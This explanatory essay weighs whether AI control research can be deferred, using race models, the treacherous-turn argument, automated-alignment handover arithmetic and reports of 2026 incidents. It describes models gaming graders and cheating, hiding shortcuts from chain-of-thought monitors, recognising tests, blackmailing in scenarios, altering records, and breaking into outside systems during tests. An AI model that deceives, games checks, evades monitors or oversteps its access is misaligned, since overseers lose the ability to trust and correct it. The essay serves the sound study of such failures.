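Evidence since the essay was published is mixed on its main claim. *The Problem* (2024), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, cites a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the field's three most cited living scientists, all signed it. After that, researchers could voice worries about extinction without fear of looking foolish, so the statement partly served as a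 fire alarm. But it gave no date for the danger, and LeCun still doesn't see an emergency.

### Forecasts that moved by decades

Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds about how soon such AI might arrive. Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio had also thought human-level AI was far off. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites his later estimate for superhuman intelligence, a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years.

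If we use that interval in the lead-time model and treat every date in it as equally likely, a 15-year programme has a one-in-three chance of finishing in time if it starts at once, and no chance if it starts ten years later. Someone who had planned around the older forecasts could have found within a few months that the whole period they had set aside for waiting was gone.

These two men's new forecasts are still uncertain, and they may have revised them too far. But both helped invent the methods behind today's AI, so they should have been among the first to see the change coming. MIRI also gives a wide range. It does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

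The time between a clear sign and real danger may also be short. MIRI gives the example of the board game Go, where in about a year AI went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Go is a narrow game with fixed rules, unlike most work. But if general abilities develop even roughly as fast, people who wait for human-level AI before they start working on control will have far less than 15 years.

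### "We'll leave the lights on"

Most people who leave control for later never planned to. In a 2014 article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined a superior alien civilisation sending the message "We'll arrive in a few decades." People would surely not tell the aliens to call when they get here and promise that "we'll leave the lights on". But the four scientists thought people were treating AI more or less this way, since only a few non-profit institutes were doing serious research on the problem.

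The comparison with aliens leaves out two differences. The aliens announce roughly when they will come, but nobody can promise that superintelligence will arrive within a few decades, which makes preparation less urgent. People also have no say in what the aliens are like, whereas they design AI and can decide not to build it. This makes preparation more useful, because early research can still influence the design.

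Yudkowsky proposed a test for whether people who postpone work have a plan or are putting it off out of habit. Anyone who says that nothing useful can be done yet about aliens on their way to Earth should have a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to do it. Ord passed this test because he said which work should come first and when the rest should follow, but Ng had no such plan.

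In 2015, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discussed a good objection to early work on AI control, which is that it could later look quaint. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, for example, he might have recommended keeping the punch cards in a locked box. Alexander replied that the aim was to find problems that would affect broad classes of minds, not to write a conscience for an AI of 2075. One such problem is that any system that learns from rewards, whether a rat with an electrode in its brain or a computer program, has a reason to tamper with whatever measures the reward.

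Research on corrigibility gives some support both to working on control early and to waiting. Soares and colleagues asked a real question about off buttons years before anyone could test a language model for resistance to shutdown. But their mathematics applies only loosely to today's trained networks, which illustrates the difficulty of designing safeguards before knowing what the technology will be.

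### When the first failure is the last

People solve many problems despite starting late, because they can try again after a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people will not get another try with superintelligence. Once a system is powerful enough to stop people from correcting it, they cannot correct the first serious failure, so the method of control has to work the first time it is used on such a system.

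Suppose that each attempt to build a safe system has a 1 in 3 chance of success. Engineers who can make ten independent attempts have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and a better chance if they learn from their mistakes. Equally skilled engineers who have only one attempt succeed a third of the time. A good record in fields that allow many attempts is therefore weak evidence of how well people would do with one.

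Control is an odd problem to leave to others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the argument that people can put off the other challenges superintelligence will bring, since an aligned superintelligence could help solve them. This argument doesn't cover alignment, because the superintelligence would have to be aligned before it could provide that help.

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines that differ on whether the effects of advanced AI would be irreversible. Under the extinction doctrine, people could not regain control of a superintelligence once it began pursuing goals incompatible with theirs. Under the dominance doctrine, the first superintelligence would also bring permanent change, but its operators would keep control of it and could use it to overpower everyone else. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many jobs without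 overturning the economic and political order, so no single failure would be final.

The failures so far were all correctable. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, people investigated what had happened. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about systems that could prevent such an investigation, so this doesn't refute them. But it shows that developers get some practice first, and Yudkowsky and Soares's claim becomes much weaker if lessons from correctable failures carry over to systems that nobody could correct. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes them as extremely pessimistic and says that they want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, but that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. That is consistent with their argument, which gives a reason to be ready before the first attempt but doesn't prove that the attempt must fail.

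### When correction becomes too expensive

People can also lose the ability to correct a technology even when no machine resists them. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change has become slow and expensive.

Suppose a country lets an AI run its power grid. In the first year, engineers can switch back to the old system in an afternoon. After ten years, the old control rooms have closed and their staff have retired. If engineers then discover a dangerous flaw, they may still be able to turn the AI off, but doing so would cut power to hospitals.

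The first half of the dilemma supports Ng and Hanson, since it explains why early work may miss its target, but the second half explains why they can't simply wait until they know more. Collingridge advised preferring choices that remain easy to reverse. For the power grid, this means keeping the control rooms open and the staff in practice, which costs money every year and will look wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong. A country can do this without knowing how to control a superintelligence. Deferring work on control is much safer where people pay to keep choices reversible, but competitors who don't will have lower costs.

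### The lead as a budget for caution

Scott Alexander made a similar point about developers in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests and adjusts his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who works as quickly as possible and so finishes first if they start at the same point.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled such races in *Racing to the Precipice*, where even developers who fully understand the danger skimp on safety. In a simple version with two developers, A is ahead of B by Δ. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, and loses *s* units of progress by doing so. Whoever is then ahead builds the AI. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* is the enmity between them, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

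If A chooses safety *s*, B can overtake by choosing a little less than *s* − Δ. That is worth almost *s* − Δ to B, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. B therefore stays behind only if

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

A's lead limits how cautious it can be without losing the race. If Δ is 0.1 and each developer thinks a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), A can maintain a safety level of only 0.1, and the AI causes a disaster nine times in ten. If each regards a rival's safe victory as 80 per cent as good as its own (*e* = 0.2), A can maintain a level of 0.5. Armstrong and his colleagues found that additional competitors can increase the danger. So can better information about one another's progress, because a developer that knows exactly how far behind it has fallen can work out how much safety it must give up to catch up.

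The formula also supports doing the research early. If earlier work on control halves the progress a developer loses for each unit of safety, A can achieve twice as much safety with the same lead. A developer can apply existing methods with little delay, but having to invent them during the race would use up some of its lead.

Enmity may be high in practice. Amadori and colleagues explain that people who hold the dominance doctrine expect a small lead to become permanent, because once AI does most AI research, the developer with the best AI improves fastest and the gap keeps growing. Someone who believes this has good reason to treat second place as a disaster. Under the replacement doctrine, there is no permanent lead to win, so the model greatly exaggerates the danger. The model also leaves out agreements. Two developers who both fear a disaster would do better to slow down together, if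 each could verify that the other was slowing down.

### What favours starting late

People have made many technologies safe by using them. LeCun's jet engines are one example, and nuclear power is in some ways another, since engineers learned from each accident. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that the "culture of safety" in advanced societies will deal with serious risks from AI in the same way. Russell answers that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out possible failures and preventing them, so it can't be a reason to stop pointing them out. He adds that the nuclear industry lost much of its potential growth because of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. From 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate it had just before Chernobyl. Even when people can recover from a failure, they may lose most of the benefits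 they were hurrying to get.

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 are a better precedent for acting late. They paused some experiments before the new technique had harmed anybody, resumed them under rules that matched containment to the estimated risk, and relaxed the rules as they gained experience. This suggests that experts can act in time without starting decades in advance. But the biologists already knew how to contain a microbe, and few of them had much money at stake, so in the terms of the race model their safeguards required little sacrifice and their enmity was low.

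Postponing AI itself would also have a price. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2026 working paper, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would give them 1,400. If the choice is between launching now and never, and the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, launching increases life expectancy when

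(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The calculation is based only on the average number of years people gain. By that measure, a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would be just as justified if the other three gained 1,400 years each, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42. Few people would accept that. Bostrom also tried models in which people value each additional year of life less than the one before, and in these the best launch date is generally later.

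How long to wait before deploying superintelligent AI depends heavily on whose interests count. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 per cent today and falls by a tenth of its value each year. In Bostrom's basic model, which counts the life-years of people now alive, the best delay is about eight months, because 2.5 per cent of them die in every year of waiting. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) instead weighs the risk from AI against other risks to humanity as a whole. If those other risks come to 0.1 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year reduces the AI risk by more than the other risks add. Under the same assumptions about AI risk, the best delay is about 29 years, when the AI risk is just under 1 per cent. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, and he worried that selfish developers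 would accept more.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, similarly concludes that delay reduces total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks. Bostrom accepts in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that any overall judgement would have to include this perspective. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's model implies that older people should generally be more impatient for superintelligence than the young, but Haggstrom, who is 58, says his greater fear is that AI will kill him before he is 65.

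None of this shows that people should put off research on control. In Bostrom's model, faster progress on safety usually makes an early launch less dangerous, so anyone who wants superintelligence soon has more reason to start that research now. But the paper supports concentrating part of the effort near the end, because researchers can study only a system's predecessors until the system itself exists. Once they can test the real system, Bostrom expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, often for months or a few years.

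He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may move to less careful countries or to the military. If hardware keeps improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively when it ends. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its own lead on extra precautions, as A does in the race model. But he writes that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that the front-runner's lead, whatever it is, is a few months.

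## Can control be worked out step by step on weaker systems?

Bostrom's safety windfall would come at the very end, but developers hope to have learned most of what they need from weaker systems before then. This is the most defensible form of deferral, because it means working on control all along and putting off only the part that concerns machines nobody has built.

### Learning from each release

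OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) is the classic statement of this approach, which is called iterative deployment. OpenAI wrote that things often turn out more strangely in practice than in theory, so it would deploy weaker versions first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Suppose a shop's AI agent grants a refund to anyone who claims to be a lawyer. Customers take advantage, the shop complains, and the developer adds such cases to the training and testing of the next model. The shop loses a few hundred pounds, and the developer learns of the flaw before anyone puts a similar agent in charge of a bank.

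In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander explained that this approach is appealing because people can prepare better when change is gradual and they have concrete AIs to think about. In terms of Bostrom's fable, the sparrows would practise on a series of gradually larger owls. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI later stopped expecting one dramatic breakthrough and came to see progress as continuous, which makes current systems a better guide to future ones. OpenAI has also written that empirical safety research could help people decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems that can improve themselves.

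The April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). They accept that AI's impact may be very large, but object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". They expect its effects to spread slowly, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They also argue that people will not hand a system important decisions until it has worked reliably where less is at stake. By this argument, a machine that took orders as literally as the one in Russell's cancer example would fail at lower-stakes work long before anyone let it run a hospital.

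Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and repair damage, over drastic measures against superintelligence. They think such measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by oliviahelens, grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a tool people can control without technical breakthroughs. The reply is right that speed and controllability are separate questions. Electricity spread slowly, but engineers also had the advantage that a faulty cable stays faulty during an inspection, whereas an AI system might behave differently when it is being tested.

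### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's objection is that weak systems may behave well because they are weak. Imagine a system that wants something its makers would not allow. If it tries to take it, it succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, its makers retrain it and it gets nothing. By cooperating, it gets a modest share *b* of what it wants. Rebelling pays only if

*p* > *b*.

Suppose *b* is 0.2. While the system is weak and *p* is 0.01, it cooperates. A few upgrades later, *p* is 0.5 and it rebels. Its goals have not changed, and its makers have had no earlier rebellion to learn from.

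A long record of good behaviour does little to rule out the possibility that a system is biding its time. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a new system is sound, a 10 per cent chance that it is careless and misbehaves in 1 run out of 100, and a 10 per cent chance that it is biding its time. The developer then watches 500 faultless runs. A careless system would have only about a 0.7 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of producing them, so the developer can nearly rule out carelessness. But a system biding its time would pass all 500 runs, just as a sound one would, so the chance that the developer has one rises slightly, from 10 to about 11 per cent.

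A good reply to Bostrom is that if abilities grow gradually, systems should be bad at deceiving people before they are good at it. Some would misjudge their strength or hide their aims clumsily, and developers would catch them. Much then depends on how the developers respond. Retraining a system until the bad behaviour stops may remove the aim behind it, or it may teach the system to hide that aim better.

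To tell these cases apart, developers need observations that the two explanations predict differently. They can watch what the system does when it thinks it is unobserved, or change the information it is given and see how its choices change. Its written reasoning and internal activity may also reveal motives that its actions don't.

### Tests that a system can recognise

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news article, reports a November study in which OpenAI checked how often six models wrote down such a suspicion. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of a sample of real work with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. So that test mostly measured how models behave when they suspect a test, although they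 usually don't suspect one when working for users.

Developers know about this problem. In a 2025 passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to give full results for a set of extreme scenarios, including an attempted murder. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had remarked so often that it was being evaluated that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations.

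The same doubt applies to one of the more encouraging results of 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google's new model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit that behaviour, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. But thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, points out that the model is much more aware of being tested than its predecessors. Google could not rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model was approaching the level of stealth at which it might undermine human oversight. In one case thezvi quotes, Argon decided against hijacking a compiler because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI", a reason that would no longer apply if the model were sure nobody would find out.

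Anthropic researchers showed in August 2026 how much a model's behavior can depend on such cues. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes, they trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model, which they named "Hacker Opus", learned to cheat readily. But on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible to it, they could get it to do the things it had refused.

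Unlike Bostrom's imagined system, which behaves better under observation, Hacker Opus behaved worse, because it had learned to associate graders with cheating. It didn't need a secret plan to do this. A developer who had run only the ordinary safety tests would still have approved it.

### Break-ins during tests

Some of the best evidence came from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, which involved four of its models and seven runs. In each, testers had set a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional machine to retrieve hidden information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that released products have. They broke into real systems belonging to outsiders, and in the most serious case Claude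 Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 systems installed.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. This is evidence against a treacherous turn, at least for these models. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a system with its own aims to act on them. The simpler explanation is that these models pursued the task recklessly, though a patient system might have let the opportunity pass.

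It was harder to establish why the models had been reckless. In July Anthropic said that they had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they had often written in their reasoning. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Its researchers had edited what Mythos 5 saw and rerun it from various points in the incident. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

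They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output piece by piece, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 seems to have read the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented much of the damage. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, but it usually carried on when the researchers reran it from the same transcript, so the original run alone would have misled them.

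Google's Gemini also entered three companies' systems during a test in May 2026, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Google said the model had stopped in all three instances. Irregular, the firm that ran the test, also built the exercises in Anthropic's four incidents.

### How long a failure can go unnoticed

Iterative deployment works only if developers notice failures before they build the next system. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Claude agents showed in four real-world attacks. The earliest attack happened in January 2026, during a test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried eight times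 to quit before it attacked an outsider's machine.

Nobody at Anthropic knew about this for about seven months. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found the other three incidents but missed a group of transcripts that included this one. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts chosen more broadly. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other case of similar severity. An alarm in January might have led someone to the faulty connection before newer models went through the same kind of exercise.

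Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes failures in which Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites or submitted forms they should not have. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of these forms to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and Anthropic thought it was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, and the police called the 72-day delay "unacceptable".

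This is a small-scale example of Wiener's problem of late criticism. The delays did limited damage because the systems were weak and their mistakes could be fixed. Such delays would matter much more if each generation of models were already helping to build the next.

### A penalty that taught silence

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use other programs to check this chain of thought for signs of trouble. The method works only if the reasoning shows what the model is really doing. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which this went wrong. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well.

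Penalising a model for writing about a shortcut is a mistake, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem succeeds 40 per cent of the time and a success scores 1 point, so honest attempts average 0.4. A shortcut always scores 1, but the penalty removes that point if the model has written about the shortcut. Cheating openly then scores 0 and cheating silently scores 1. Training strengthens whatever scores best, so it favours silent cheating, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

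*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on the shortcuts the model took during training. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its actual solutions rose by 26 per cent. Someone who counted only the words would have reported a great improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose as much as the signs of them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

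In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model in the affected run to stop mentioning them. That run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the mechanism is quite general, and it is the one that critics of iterative deployment fear.

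More encouragingly, models seem to be bad at disguising their reasoning on purpose. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March 2026 study in which researchers gave more than 13 models instructions about how to think, such as to work through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most obeyed in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, though they followed such instructions far more often in their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking obeyed 0.3 per cent of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Models that struggle to follow these instructions would probably also have trouble keeping a harmful plan out of their reasoning.

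Cheng notes an exception, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which controls its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test did not exist yet.

Honest-looking reasoning can also mislead its readers. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. The UK's AI Security Institute saw something similar in a simulation that Exame reports. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it reviewed records of the actions alone, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many records the comparison included. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped. Anthropic's newer monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents.

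### Repaired, or only out of sight?

Several results suggest that developers are making real fixes. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Biased reasoning also declined from one generation to the next on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training, so the models can't have learned to pass it by training on it. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but extra alignment training reduced the problem.

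An outside company, the security firm Gray Swan, also found progress. In December 2026 it tested how often AI agents cheat when they have the chance. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of all, and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The highest rates, reported in Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, were 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Evidently, developers don't automatically learn from one another's progress. Gray Swan warns that even the lowest rate adds up. An agent that had 100 opportunities to cheat a day, and an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating on each, would cheat at least once on 55 per cent of days.

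The record on blackmail is more ambiguous. Anthropic had found that leading models would sometimes resort to blackmail in invented scenarios. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behaviour in Claude largely to internet stories about evil AI and says that newer models no longer show it. But follow-up work published by Anthropic describes four other failures in leading models, including altering records and hiding a change to code. These may be separate faults that nobody had looked for before, in which case iterative deployment is working. Or they may come from an underlying tendency that training against blackmail didn't remove. A shrinking list of known failures wouldn't show which explanation is right, since developers add only the failures they find.

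The evidence from 2026 suggests that fixes for carelessness and cheating were real wherever developers checked them with something they had not trained on. Google's run shows what goes wrong when developers train on the same thing they check with. A system capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn would be harder to assess, because it would pass even an unfamiliar test if it recognised that it was being tested. The 30 per cent rate for Anthropic's newer models has a related weakness, since the models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the rebuilt exercise.

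The lessons also don't necessarily get easier to learn. Anthropic says that monitoring models and stopping them from gaming their training get harder as models advance, and it gives difficulties like these as a reason to slow development.

Google now avoids training models directly against its monitors or using what the monitors find as a training signal, thezvi reports. Anthropic is removing or repairing training tasks that reward models for working around restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Both policies take some restraint, because a developer who reads a model's plan to cheat has to leave the written plan unpunished and fix the task that rewarded cheating.

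## Could AI systems solve the control problem for us?

When Anthropic searched its records for further break-ins, it relied on Claude to read far more transcripts than a team of researchers could. If AI can help find failures, it may also work out how to prevent them. The most ambitious form of deferral would leave most of the control problem to AI.

### From Good's suggestion to a four-year deadline

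I. J. Good suggested an early version of this idea in 1982, which was to build the machine first and ask it the philosophical questions afterwards. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, Good's reason was that after 2,500 years the philosophical problems were "nowhere near solution". In the 1960s he had wanted a machine docile enough to explain how to control it. Under the 1982 suggestion, the machine would also have to explain ethics. People would have little reason to believe its explanation, because nobody would have made the machine ethical before it gave one.

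Later versions of the idea start with a weaker AI. In August 2022, OpenAI published a plan to train AI with human feedback, then train AI to help people evaluate difficult work, and finally train AI to do alignment research. The AI doing the research would only need to match people at it. OpenAI expected people to check the results, because it thought evaluating alignment research was much easier than producing it.

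In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. Singh (2026) explains in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that superalignment means keeping AI aligned once it is more capable than the people supervising it. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

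The team's short life shows that a company can promise resources for later and then use them for something else. It is little evidence of whether the team's method could work. OpenAI has kept the general idea, though Pachocki wants people to stay involved as the automated researchers improve.

### How each machine would vouch for the next

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, set out a typical version of the plan before criticising it:

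1. People build Agent 0, which can write code, run experiments and design tests. They confirm that it is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a hidden objective.
2. Agent 0 and human researchers look for ways to align Agent 1, which is slightly more capable.
3. They combine their evidence into an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the team studying Agent 2.
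5. Agents do a larger share of the work in each round, and take over the main responsibility once they are better than people at all of it.

The hope is that each gap will be small enough for the current agent to do the extra research. People would then only need to establish for themselves that Agent 0 is sound. At first they would also choose the research directions and judge what the results mean. Later they would be more like a funding body that reads reports from the scientists it pays.

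### The arithmetic of ten handovers

Suppose that each handover has a 95 per cent chance of preserving what people intended, independently of the others. The chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A developer could be right to feel confident about each step and still have about a 40 per cent chance of ending up with a system that people did not intend.

This calculation assumes that nobody repairs a failed handover. Let *d* be the probability that somebody notices a failure and repairs it before the next handover. Then

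P(all ten succeed) = [1 − 0.05(1 − *d*)]¹⁰.

| Failures that people catch and repair | Chance that one handover ends well | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 97.5% | 78% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% |
| 98% | 99.9% | 99% |

Catching most failures helps a great deal, but a developer who wants a 99 per cent chance of overall success has to catch 49 out of every 50. Smaller steps may also help, though they require more handovers. If halving the gap between agents only halves the risk of each handover, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, all twenty handovers again succeed about 60 per cent of the time. If it cuts the risk to a quarter, or 1.25 per cent, that chance rises to about 78 per cent.

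The failures may not be independent, and this can improve the odds. If every handover relies on the same method, and there is a 5 per cent chance that a flaw in it ruins them all, the whole chain has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding.

A check helps much less if it tends to miss the same errors that the research contains. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80 per cent of failures. If they miss failures independently, only 4 per cent get past both, and all ten handovers succeed about 98 per cent of the time. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and the chance of all ten succeeding stays at 90 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to share many blind spots because they have the same training data, training methods and often the same network weights.

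*d* is also unlikely to stay constant along the chain. People can check Agent 1 fairly well, but by Agent 8 they may depend on Agent 7's account of the evidence. If an earlier handover has failed, that account may itself need checking.

### Does the helper already have to be trustworthy?

People want an AI's help with alignment because they don't know how to make a very capable AI trustworthy. But if they can't trust the AI helping them, they can't accept its advice without checking it. The AI could put subtle errors into its research or hold back its best ideas.

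The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take a while. If a stranger suggests 83 and 97, a short multiplication confirms the answer, whatever the stranger's motives. The proofs Claude wrote for software libraries have the same advantage, because a separate program checks every step.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined in 2025 how much alignment research is like this. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it:

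- Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model lies on a test.
- Ordinary science has no single score, but experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can only think about an argument and discuss it, and they often go on disagreeing.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the alignment research that experiments can test. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers to prepare for or whether the evidence shows that a system is safe.

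He answers the circularity objection by arguing that the helper needs to be only as good at alignment research as the best human experts. He calls such a helper an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people lose nothing by aiming for it first. He is cautiously optimistic that they can build it mainly through experiments they already know how to judge. The helper could then run many more experiments on ways of checking conceptual work. Similarly, people don't have to do much physics themselves to build an AI that can do physics.

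One such experiment would keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training. Physicists from other fields would then try to reach those results with the AI's help. If one way of questioning the AI reliably led them to the right answer, people would have some reason to use that method where nobody knows the answer.

Trust still matters, because people rarely judge work without considering where it came from. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because Bob could hardly have invented such a detailed and consistent story, but a superintelligence could have. Similarly, an employer's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug that an employee has deliberately hidden. Carlsmith considers getting good research even from scheming AIs, and finds the idea quite scary.

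The reply therefore works best where a checker can verify the answer directly, as with the two factors. No single observation can confirm the claim that a system has no hidden aim, although a single act of sabotage would refute it, and a checker may have to search almost as widely as the researcher did.

Carlsmith's argument gives some support to deferral. He expects that an AI able to take control from people could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. If so, somebody would probably have a capable helper for at least a while before the danger arrived. They would still need honest work from it, and enough time and computing power to use it.

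### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, because a safety assessment could convince everyone and still be wrong.

Training is one cause because, as with the power-grid design, people can reward only what looks right to them, so the errors that remain will tend to be those they overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would let the model under test see what the researchers are testing for.

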